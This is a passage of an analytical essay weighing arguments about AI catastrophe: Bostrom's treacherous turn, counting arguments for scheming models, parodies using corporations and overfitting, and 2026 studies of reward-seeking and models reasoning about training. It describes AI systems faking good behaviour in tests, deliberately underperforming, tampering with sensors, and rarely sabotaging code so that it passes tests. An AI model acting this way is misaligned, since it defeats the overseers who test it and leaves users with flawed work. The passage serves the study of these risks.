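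Competition is a more familiar reason to think that a pause could increase the risk. If a careful company stops and less careful rivals carry on, the rivals will soon have the most advanced systems. This is a strong objection to one company pausing alone, but a weak objection to a treaty that binds all of them, unless some could cheat undetected.

Safety research might also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe, and there is a precedent for this. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success attracted a lot of investment in AI. This precedent counts against safety research that makes AI products more useful, but much less against testing whether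 a finished model would help someone build a weapon. It is also unclear whether the method raised the risk overall, because powerful models that ignored instructions would have their own dangers.

These differ from an invented story in which a pause puts thousands of engineers out of work, one of them founds a doomsday cult, and the cult releases a plague. Nobody can rule this out, but it fails Hansson's test of alternative causes, because an AI boom might just as easily make an engineer rich enough to found the cult. The objection about competition passes that test, because rivals can overtake a company that has stopped more easily than one that hasn't. Anyone who uses the symmetry tests against a warning should also apply them to the reversal.

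### When the possibilities do not cancel

A reversal defeats an argument that rests on possibility alone, but it weakens as evidence comes to favour one direction. In the earlier example, a government expects a safety rule to lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. If an opponent shows that the rule would also add 0.02 percentage points to the risk by helping a reckless foreign company, the rule saves 6.4 million lives in expectation instead of eight million. To reverse the advice, the opponent has to argue that the added risk is more than 0.1 points, not just more than zero.

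When the stakes are this large, even a slight difference between the chances of opposite outcomes seems to matter. Rendall discusses the possibility that television broadcasts will attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, so should a vague hunch about which is larger decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*? Rendall thinks people shouldn't dismiss the question without considering it. He compares it with the worry that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which he thinks was worth taking into account even if the chance was only about three in a million.

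The comparison is doubtful, because physicists could calculate what the bomb would do to the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate what aliens would think of television. A hunch is hardly evidence if someone can easily come up with an equally plausible hunch for the opposite conclusion. Someone who gives up television because of such a hunch, on the grounds that the stakes are enormous, is reasoning much like the victim of Pascal's mugging.

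## Corporations, hidden hostility and arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning also yields conclusions known to be false, as Manson showed for the catastrophe principle. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives a simpler example, the argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either.

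An argument can prove too much and still have a true conclusion. One of the blog's readers imagined someone arguing that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. By that reasoning, marriage is wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. The parody shows that the argument left something out. Another reader supplied the missing premise, that a slave can't leave. With that premise, the argument no longer applies to marriage in general, and it better explains why slavery is wrong.

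A parody that exposes an unstated premise can therefore strengthen the argument it targets if the premise is true, though the defender may still seem evasive. A third reader disliked the tactic because the honest reply is often a subtle distinction, which an audience will mistake for an excuse.

### Corporations in place of AI systems

Kuipers (2012) saw very little risk of robots taking over the world but thought that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. According to the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, people who make this comparison tend to divide along political lines. Some conclude that corporations need much tighter control, and others conclude that advanced AI will be about as manageable as corporations have been.

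Katja Grace turned the comparison into a parody. She took her own three-premise statement of the case for AI risk and wrote "corporation" where it had said "AI system". In shortened form, the two versions compare like this:

| The AI argument | The corporation parody | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable. | Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable. | Yes |
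| Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended. | (Grace leaves this line unchanged.) | No |
| The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody can specify human goals usefully, and a goal like "maximise company revenue" works for a while and then does terrible harm. | The outcomes corporations want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, for the same reasons. | Yes |
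| Machine learning generally leaves systems with goals other than the ones they were trained on. | (Grace leaves this line almost unchanged.) | No |
| If most of these systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future, because they are far more intelligent than people. | If most corporations have bad goals, they will take control of the future, because they are far more intelligent than people. | Yes |

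Grace concedes that "a couple of pieces don't carry over", but says they don't seem integral. She doesn't list them, but she must mean the lines about machine learning. She is probably right that the parody can do without them, because substitutes are easy to write. For example, a company that pays its managers a bonus for sales may teach them to care about the sales figures and not about the company.

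Corporations cause real problems, Grace says, but people don't generally think they will end the world. Someone might explain this by saying that corporations aren't smart enough, are too poorly coordinated, or are made of humans who can rein them in. Grace answers that the original argument then has to mention these facts, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* made the same point in 2024.

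The demand is fair. One commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* thought it unnecessary, because some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk "if left unchecked". But the commenter thereby concedes Grace's point, since the checks on corporations are another fact that the original argument leaves out.

### Whether corporations could become powerful enough

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains only a small part of humanity, and its members have partly different aims and lose a lot of effort in coordinating. Even Walmart, with about 2.1 million staff, employs only about one person in 4,000 worldwide. Jenner and Treutlein accept that an extremely well-coordinated corporation could be dangerous. They also think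 that economic competition could end very badly in the long run, though this would happen much more slowly than AI is improving.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes the limits of corporations in more detail. Boeing's engineers can design a far better aircraft together than any of them could alone because they can divide up the work, but they couldn't divide up a game of Go in the same way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would not have played Go much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Hiring more people also doesn't make a company think faster. An AI system might be able to think much faster than people, redesign itself, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

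Grace's short statement of the argument did not include this premise about power. It defines "superhuman" as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a standard Boeing already meets when it designs aircraft. Her third premise does mention "ultra-powerful capabilities" and systems that improve themselves, but the parody mentions them too, so they can't explain the difference. However, people who worry about AI had already made the point about power elsewhere, for example in Arbital's list, so they didn't invent it to escape the parody. Jenner and Treutlein include it in their own version of the argument, in which people keep building more capable systems until some of those systems could overpower humanity.

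Their version can also be parodied. Weapons have improved for thousands of years, and a soldier with a machine gun could defeat a company of men with swords. By the same reasoning, if weapons keep improving, one soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world. Nobody expects this, because everyone else's weapons improve too, and a soldier who wants to seize power needs many others to join the plot and not betray it.

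The premise therefore needs evidence that AI systems will become too capable for people's defences, which may include other AI systems, or that they will side with one another against people. The joint attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence that they will side with one another, because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Slower improvement would also give people more time to adapt. METR judged that a leading model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, which is mildly reassuring about the pace of improvement, at least for that model.

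### Governments and goals

Governments may be a better comparison than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and one would expect the most powerful organisations to pose the largest risks. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them. Some have seized great power over their own people, with disastrous results, although none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

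If we rewrite Grace's parody to be about governments, its conclusion is no longer clearly absurd. Many people think governments might destroy civilisation, and they may take the parallel as a reason to worry about AI too. Corporations also owe their good record partly to governments, which would never let a company keep nuclear weapons. The East India Company had a large private army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

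Even so, the record of governments only partly supports the AI argument. Rival governments of similar strength restrain one another, and rival AI systems might do the same. Every government also needs the cooperation of many people, from soldiers to tax collectors. An AI system that could do their work would not need them, but the claim that AI will be able to do it needs separate evidence.

None of this answers the parody of Grace's second premise, about bad goals. Her reasons for expecting AI systems to have terrible goals apply about as well to corporations, yet corporations' goals overlap enough with people's that many people broadly favour them. So her reasons are not sufficient as they stand, regardless of how powerful corporations are.

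A defender can answer that the people inside a corporation keep its goals tolerable. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. (The standard imaginary misaligned AI has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible.) This difference is relevant but not enough, because an AI system with no human members might still learn human-like goals from its training. Grace thinks this is possible, noting that image generators learned to draw convincing human faces and rarely leave out the nose. Jenner and Treutlein reply that training rewards what looks good to people, and that a system might learn to tamper with the sensors so that everything looks fine. The history of corporations can't settle this dispute, which is about how AI systems learn.

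Arbital also lists as a difference that a paperclip maximiser is "actually motivated" to kill everyone. This can't answer Grace, who was asking for a reason to expect such motives.

### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

Developers who are unsure of an AI system's goals could test it in a closed, simulated environment and release it only after it has behaved well many times. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom objects that an intelligent enough system with hostile goals would behave well during the tests in order to be released, then act against people only when they could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. The system might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to seem weaker than it is.

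*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, a 2015 paper by the legal scholar John Danaher, compares this move with a defence of belief in God. Many atheists argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. When a deer dies in agony in a forest fire, unseen, its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good. They conclude that it probably doesn't serve one, and that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is probably pointless", because God knows vastly more than people do and may have reasons that people can't imagine.

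Bostrom also appeals to a mind far superior to ours, in his case to reject the step from "seems safe" to "is probably safe". Danaher admits three differences between this argument and the theist's. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while an AI system would only be extremely so. God is also supposed to have created the whole universe, so that everything in it is evidence of his intentions. Finally, the theist is explaining away apparent evil, while Bostrom is explaining away apparent goodness. Danaher thinks the arguments are still similar despite these differences.

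Critics say sceptical theism proves too much. Suppose you find a small child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. You should obviously help. But a sceptical theist who thinks any suffering may serve some unknown greater good has no grounds for confidence that helping is right.

Danaher finds a similar problem with the treacherous turn. If an AI system can hide its intelligence, one might already be doing so. Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could be waiting for people to release it onto the roads or into hospitals. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in a 2015 blog post, *A disturbing parallel between AI futurology and religion*. He at first thought the comparison unfair, because Bostrom was describing a future machine and sceptical theists think they are in this predicament now. He dropped the objection when he reached the passage about Watson,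 and wrote that he didn't know what to make of the parallel.

Danaher sees two ways to respond. We can dismiss the suspicion as absurd, and so abandon or revise Bostrom's idea, or we can accept the idea and become far more worried than Bostrom is. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains at length the philosophers' saying for this situation, that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Two people agree that A implies B, but one believes A and infers B, while the other disbelieves B and gives up A. Danaher declines to choose between the two responses, and says he wants to "debug" the case for AI risk, not ridicule it.

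### The case for calling it absurd

Danaher gives two reasons for thinking the suspicion absurd. First, engineers constantly and successfully predict a machine's future behaviour from its past behaviour. Second, Bostrom seems to be repeating an old puzzle from David Hume, who argued that the sun's having risen every day so far does not establish that it will rise tomorrow. People can see Hume's point and still rightly ignore it in practical matters such as setting an alarm clock.

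The comparison with Hume is unconvincing. Bostrom describes how a system could do well on tests *because* it is dangerous, whereas nobody thinks that the sun rises in order to mislead astronomers. People take such possibilities seriously in ordinary life. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them, and once this came out, passing every test would have been a foolish reason to trust the cars. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and also describes a case in which nobody planned the deception. Researchers who were evolving digital organisms wanted to prevent them from replicating quickly, so they checked how fast the organisms replicated during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly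 the rest of the time.

The engineers' good record is a better reason, but it comes almost entirely from machines that did not know anyone was testing them. It supports trusting a lift or a spam filter, and it supported trusting Watson, because nobody had any independent reason to think Watson could plan a deception. A hidden superintelligence would also have had to learn to deceive without its developers noticing any clumsy attempts. AI systems have weaker predecessors that people can study, whereas God, as theists describe him, has none. The models that broke into outside companies in 2026 behaved so recklessly that they are unlikely to have been secretly waiting for the right moment to act.

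One version of the suspicion does deserve Danaher's charge. Someone might say that bad behaviour proves an AI system hostile and that good behaviour proves it cunning. Let H be the proposition that the system is hostile. Then

P(H) = P(H | good) × P(good) + P(H | bad) × P(bad).

The probability of H before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. If bad behaviour would raise it and has some chance of happening, good behaviour must lower it, at least slightly, so it is a mistake to become more worried whatever the result. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no theory that data could falsify. A person can accept the treacherous turn argument without making this mistake by treating good behaviour as only slightly reassuring.

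### The case for stopping all research

On Danaher's other branch, people who take the treacherous turn seriously should shut down all existing AI research and hope that no system has already made the turn. He argues that they can't appeal to AI's benefits, because a system that plans far ahead could provide benefits now as part of a scheme that ends in disaster.

This goes too far, because a test that tells you nothing leaves you with whatever probability you had before it. A person who thought there was one chance in a thousand that a system was hostile should still think so after an uninformative test. To justify shutting down all research, one needs a reason to think that hostile goals were fairly likely to begin with, such as the arguments behind Grace's second premise. The mere possibility of a secret plan is not enough. An AI system could also be hiding its abilities for our benefit,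 perhaps so that nobody uses them to build a weapon. With no evidence about its goals, this guess is as good as the hostile one, so the argument fails Hansson's test of alternative effects. Danaher himself says in a note that an infinitesimal probability of catastrophe shouldn't count, though 5% or 10% might.

The branch also treats all AI research alike, even though a program that sorts photographs doesn't need a long-term plan and shutting it down would protect nobody.

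### How much a clean record is worth

Danaher concludes that people need to settle how likely a scenario has to be before it matters. A first step is to state the premise that Bostrom's argument needs, which is that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety *if the system can tell that it is in a test and has something to gain by passing*. This premise does not apply to lifts, Watson or the sunrise. Researchers can also check whether a given system meets the condition, and in experiments some models have already recognised tests and behaved deceptively.

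Kovařík and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on it. A company runs 1,000 tests on an AI system that writes computer code. Before the tests, the chance that the system is misaligned is 50%. A misaligned system slips a security flaw into 1% of its programs, at random, and an aligned one never does. If the system passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 50:50 to

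0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ : 1,

which is less than 1 in 20,000. Under these assumptions the critics of Bostrom are right, and testing works very well.

Now suppose that a misaligned system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise sabotages 1% of its programs as before. Only the tests that it fails to recognise can catch it. Extending the example in this way gives the following results:

| Share of the 1,000 tests that the system recognises | Chance that it is misaligned after a clean record |
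|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 47% |
| All | 50% |

Good behaviour is excellent evidence in the first row of the table and worthless in the last. The treacherous turn is a claim that advanced systems will be near the bottom, whereas Danaher, in appealing to the engineers' record, assumes that they will stay near the top. A system that recognises half of the tests is still much nearer to the top than the bottom, so tests can be useful even when a system recognises some of them.

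A patient system could get past some tests even if they were better disguised. If it couldn't tell tests from real use, it might sabotage only one program in 1,000. It would then have about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passed, it would plant about ten flaws in its first 10,000 real programs. Running 10,000 tests would cut its chance of passing to about 1 in 22,000. To have a decent chance of passing that many, it would have to sabotage programs even more rarely, which would limit the damage unless a single act were enough to cause a catastrophe.

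## Counting arguments and the parallel with overfitting

Whether good test results should reassure anyone depends partly on how likely hostile goals were before the tests. Some people use a counting argument to conclude that hostile goals are likely. They argue that far more goals would lead an AI system to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a system that fakes it. Critics have answered with a parody about how networks learn arithmetic, which meets the conditions for refutation better than most parodies do.

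### The argument for expecting schemers

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts with random parameters and, after each batch of tasks, adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have earned a higher score, or reward. The reward depends only on what the model does, so two models that do the same things for different reasons earn the same reward.

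The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), defines a schemer as a model that understands its own training and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Scheming is narrower than faking. A model whose only goal is reward may flatter its users to earn it, but that model isn't a schemer.

In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Models with any of these goals could do well:

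| What the model wants | Why it collects the coins |
|---|---|
| Gold coins | It wants them, as its developers intended. |
| Round gold things | In training, the only round gold things are coins. |
| Reward | Coins earn reward. |
| Paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, over the long run | Good behaviour may stop developers from changing its goal, so that it can pursue the goal later. |

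Only a model in the last row is a schemer, but that row contains a vast number of goals. The counting argument goes like this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward.
3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

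The argument assumes that scheming would work. Carlsmith is not sure, because training might keep changing a model's goals however well the model behaved, and the model's chance of gaining power might be too small to make scheming worthwhile.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. The last step would follow if SGD were equally likely to produce each of the models that score well, but he sees no good reason to assume that. He compares the argument to guessing where Bob had dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and Bob chooses among them at random, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may go to a Mexican restaurant even though there are more Chinese ones.

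Training that favors some goals can select them even when they are vastly outnumbered. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this numerical advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. Engineers likewise build working cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts is useless.

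Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think that training avoids schemers. He admits that this is not very principled. The number of goals still matters, though. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that is only one odd goal. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

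### A parody about memorising

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published their parody in February 2024, in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The parody is about overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too literally and fails on new ones, like a pupil who memorises the answers to last year's exam and can't answer this year's.

Suppose the training examples are two points on a graph, (1, 1) and (2, 2). The obvious pattern is the straight line y = x, which gives 3 when x is 3. But every curve of the form

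y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through both points, whatever number c is, and gives 3 + 2c when x is 3. With c = 100, that is 203. Only c = 0 gives the line, so if the line is the true pattern, nearly all the curves that fit the examples are badly wrong elsewhere.

Counting arguments like this once led many people to assume that a model with more parameters than training examples must overfit. Belrose and Pope use that assumption to build a parallel to the strict counting argument. In their version, a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

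They illustrate the numbers with an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. A function chosen at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million other problems right. The share that would get more than half of them right was too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. By the counting argument, the network was practically certain to fail on new problems, but networks trained in this way do learn to add.

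Networks can compute the bad functions, which removes one objection to counting them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope also describe, showed this by training networks to generalise badly. They rewarded the networks for right answers on the training examples and for wrong answers on a second set. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new examples. In one comparison, where guessing would score 50%, the poisoned networks stayed below 53% and an ordinary one reached 98.5%. The two kinds often had quite similar parameters, so there are plenty of bad networks close to the good ones, and SGD ordinarily misses them.

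The parody's premises are easier to defend than the target's. Anyone can calculate how many functions fit 992 sums, but nobody has a list of possible goals. A network can also overfit whether or not doing so is a clever strategy. We know the parody's conclusion is false without settling anything about AI risk, because networks that always overfitted would be useless, and companies sell networks that work.

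### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope say both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, under which every possible outcome gets the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. They point out that the principle works for dice because manufacturers make dice fair. In other cases, the probabilities can depend on how one divides up the outcomes.

The LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

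- Choose the chord's two ends at random. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The point has to be in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It has to fall inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

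All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely. With the coin-collecting models, too, the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. If each row of the table is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 25%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. If we divide the models into schemers and non-schemers, it is 50%. If we count individual goals, it is close to 100%.

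Counting therefore can't settle how likely scheming is unless we know something about how training selects among the possibilities. Still, *counting arguments in ai safety* treats counting as some evidence, and is as skeptical of confident optimists as of confident pessimists. One reader objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them. The author replied that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments".

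A defender could try to restrict the principle to whatever is fundamental in explaining the rest, a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Huemer that Belrose and Pope discuss. If a model had a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it, counting goals might be legitimate even though counting behaviours is not. Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD would build such a slot, because training a network as a whole usually works better than assembling it from separate parts. They think a model's goals are mostly a way of describing its behaviour. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals explain a lot of what people do, such as buying a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. The same may be true of models, but even if a model has a goal slot, it doesn't follow that SGD is equally likely to fill it with any goal.

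Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support such a low figure, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. Belrose and Pope also offer some separate evidence about what networks learn easily. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to act against its developers in response to a subtle cue. This preference does little to prevent scheming if models can already recognise tests and behave differently in them, as some have in experiments.

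### Bob plays golf

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism, but replied that giving overfitting a substantial probability was reasonable before seeing the evidence. He returned to the example of Bob, whose city now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Going by the numbers, we would guess that Bob went to the cinema last week, but then we learn that he played golf. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about his dinner much.

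He also asked what his critics would use instead of the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to give each person about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer, even though the town, unlike dice, was not designed to produce equal chances.

This reply protects the hazy argument much better than the strict one. Someone who thought overfitting was 60% likely and turned out to be wrong may still have reasoned well. The strict argument made overfitting virtually certain, so being wrong damages it far more.

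The comparison with Bob is slightly misleading, however, because a taste for golf has nothing to do with a taste for noodles, whereas overfitting and scheming both depend on what SGD favours. Carlsmith accepts that the success of neural networks could be evidence against scheming, but says the critics then have to name something that SGD favours and schemers lack. Consistency between old and new examples doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, since a straight line is simpler than a curve that bends to hit every point, but a preference for simplicity might also favour schemers, because they are free to have very simple goals.

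Carlsmith doubts that schemers would benefit much from having simpler goals. By his rough estimate, representing a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of a very large model's parameters. The extra reasoning that a schemer needs, to get from "I want staples" to "I should do well in training", might use a thousandth of the model's computation. If so, training would tend to favour non-schemers, though he warns that the calculation may not apply to real models.

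A bigger difference between the two cases is that developers can detect overfitting by testing the network on examples they kept out of training, and can change something if it fails. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues using a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, because running right no longer earned the full reward in every game. The same change would not correct a schemer, which would fetch the coin wherever it was. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes made the general point that scheming lets a model with any goal give the right answers in training, though he thought scheming was far beyond the model in that game.

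Networks generalise well. This is strong evidence against the reasoning in the strict counting argument, but only weak evidence that a capable model isn't scheming, because a schemer would generalise well too.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments himself, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted functions, each of which is a complete list of questions paired with answers. SGD produces something more like a program for working out the answers, and many different programs compute the same function.

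Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long, and that any bits it doesn't use can be anything. If drawing a straight line takes 100 bits, the other 900 are free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs draw the line. A program that stores every example in a table might need 600 bits for the table. That leaves 400 bits to determine what it does everywhere else, so there are only 2⁴⁰⁰ such programs altogether. Someone who counts programs would therefore expect networks to find the line, as they generally do. (The numbers are invented, but Hubinger used a straight line to make the same point.)

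If Hubinger is right, the parody and a properly stated counting argument don't use the same rule of inference, and the parody refutes only arguments that count functions. But someone then has to count the programs that scheme and those that don't. Critics replied that "more programs scheme" is a substantive claim that could easily be false. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

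The count could favour non-schemers. One critic of Carlsmith's report imagined an image generator that first draws a llama, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. There are so many possible llamas that, by a naive count, most image generators work like this. But drawing the llama uses parameters that would otherwise be free, which makes such networks rarer. A schemer's reasoning about its long-term goal also uses parameters.

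Hubinger answered that a schemer's reasoning is useful, because caring about some long-term goal might be an easy way for a model to figure out how to do well in training. That would be a relevant difference, since the llama contributes nothing. But this is a claim about what helps a model earn reward, so settling it requires studying how models learn.

### Proteins and possible minds

Creationists also use counting arguments. They count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. But selection keeps what works at every step, so evolution doesn't have to draw whole proteins at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the creationists' argument to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Working proteins also tend to resemble one another. The ones that let us see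 red and green are about 96% alike, so it is fairly easy to get from one to the other. Gyges accuses people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone of making the same mistakes as the creationists.

The comparison is fair to some of its targets. Gyges quotes the claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, no matter how people train it. Anyone who supports this claim only by pointing to the enormous number of possible minds ignores selection, just as the creationists do.

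Carlsmith's argument accounts for selection by counting only models that have already earned high reward. Selection for reward can't distinguish between models that earn the same amount, just as natural selection can't distinguish between two equally fit proteins. Gyges's point about resemblance still applies to his argument. SGD usually works on models that have already learned from human writing, and it may be hard to train such models to care about staples. But human writing is also full of people who behave well until they get the job or win the election.

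### What models did in 2026

Researchers have since begun to find out which goals real models act on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that prioritize satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores their work, over doing what their developers want. Such models are hard to spot because they behave as their developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

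The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise. They broke the promise this often:

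| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions come from a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Still, the model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

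These results count against the expectation that SGD will produce models that want what their developers intended. They are consistent with a model that wants reward for its own sake, which Carlsmith would not call a schemer, and with a schemer that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of reward-seeking covers both.

A schemer also has to think about how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, came across this kind of reasoning in transcripts of standard tests on GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar behavior more likely in future, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this unprompted, and the tests didn't mention training.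 Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests.

In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, so this was not scheming. But a model could use the same reasoning to protect an unwanted goal. The finding also slightly weakens Carlsmith's hope that the extra reasoning would put schemers at a disadvantage, since one model already does some of it unprompted. It may be hard to tell when a model is doing this. OpenAI found that, by the end of capability training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that it was unclear whether they thought they were in training.

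This evidence doesn't depend on how many goals there are, so even someone who fully accepts the overfitting parody should find 0.1% harder to defend than it was in 2024. Models have now shown two things a schemer would need, a readiness to side with the grader against their developers and an awareness that training will change them. The evidence gives less support to an estimate as high as Carlsmith's, because a model that only seeks reward could show both.

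The method of Højmark and colleagues might help distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from a schemer. Researchers could make one copy of a model believe that its scores still affect its training, and another that they no longer affect anything. A model that wants high scores for their own sake would pursue them in both cases, whereas a schemer would have no reason to pursue them if it believed they had no effect.

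## Overpopulation as a forecast of catastrophe that failed

Critics can sometimes cite a real argument whose conclusion proved false instead of inventing a parody. In the 1960s many well-informed people accepted an argument that the world was about to run out of food, but the predicted dates passed without the famines they expected. People who doubt the warnings about AI often cite this argument as a parallel.

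### The argument of *The Population Bomb*

The argument goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that unchecked population grows by multiplying, while the food supply grows only by adding. Suppose population doubles every 35 years, as it does at 2% growth a year, and every 35 years farmers add as much food as they produced at the start. After 35 years both have doubled. After 105 years there are eight times as many people but only four times as much food, so each person gets half the original ration.

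The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich brought the argument to a mass audience in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, although the publisher insisted on a single author's name. It sold more than two million copies. Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Population is growing exponentially. It had gone from 2 billion in about 1930 to nearly 4 billion, and was on course to double again.
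2. The food supply can't keep pace, because it is already close to its limits.
3. No adjustment, in births or in harvests, will come in time.
4. So hundreds of millions of people will soon starve.

Malthus's arithmetic of exponential growth doesn't give a date for the disaster. Ehrlich based his dates on a separate claim about farming, that food production was already near its limits.

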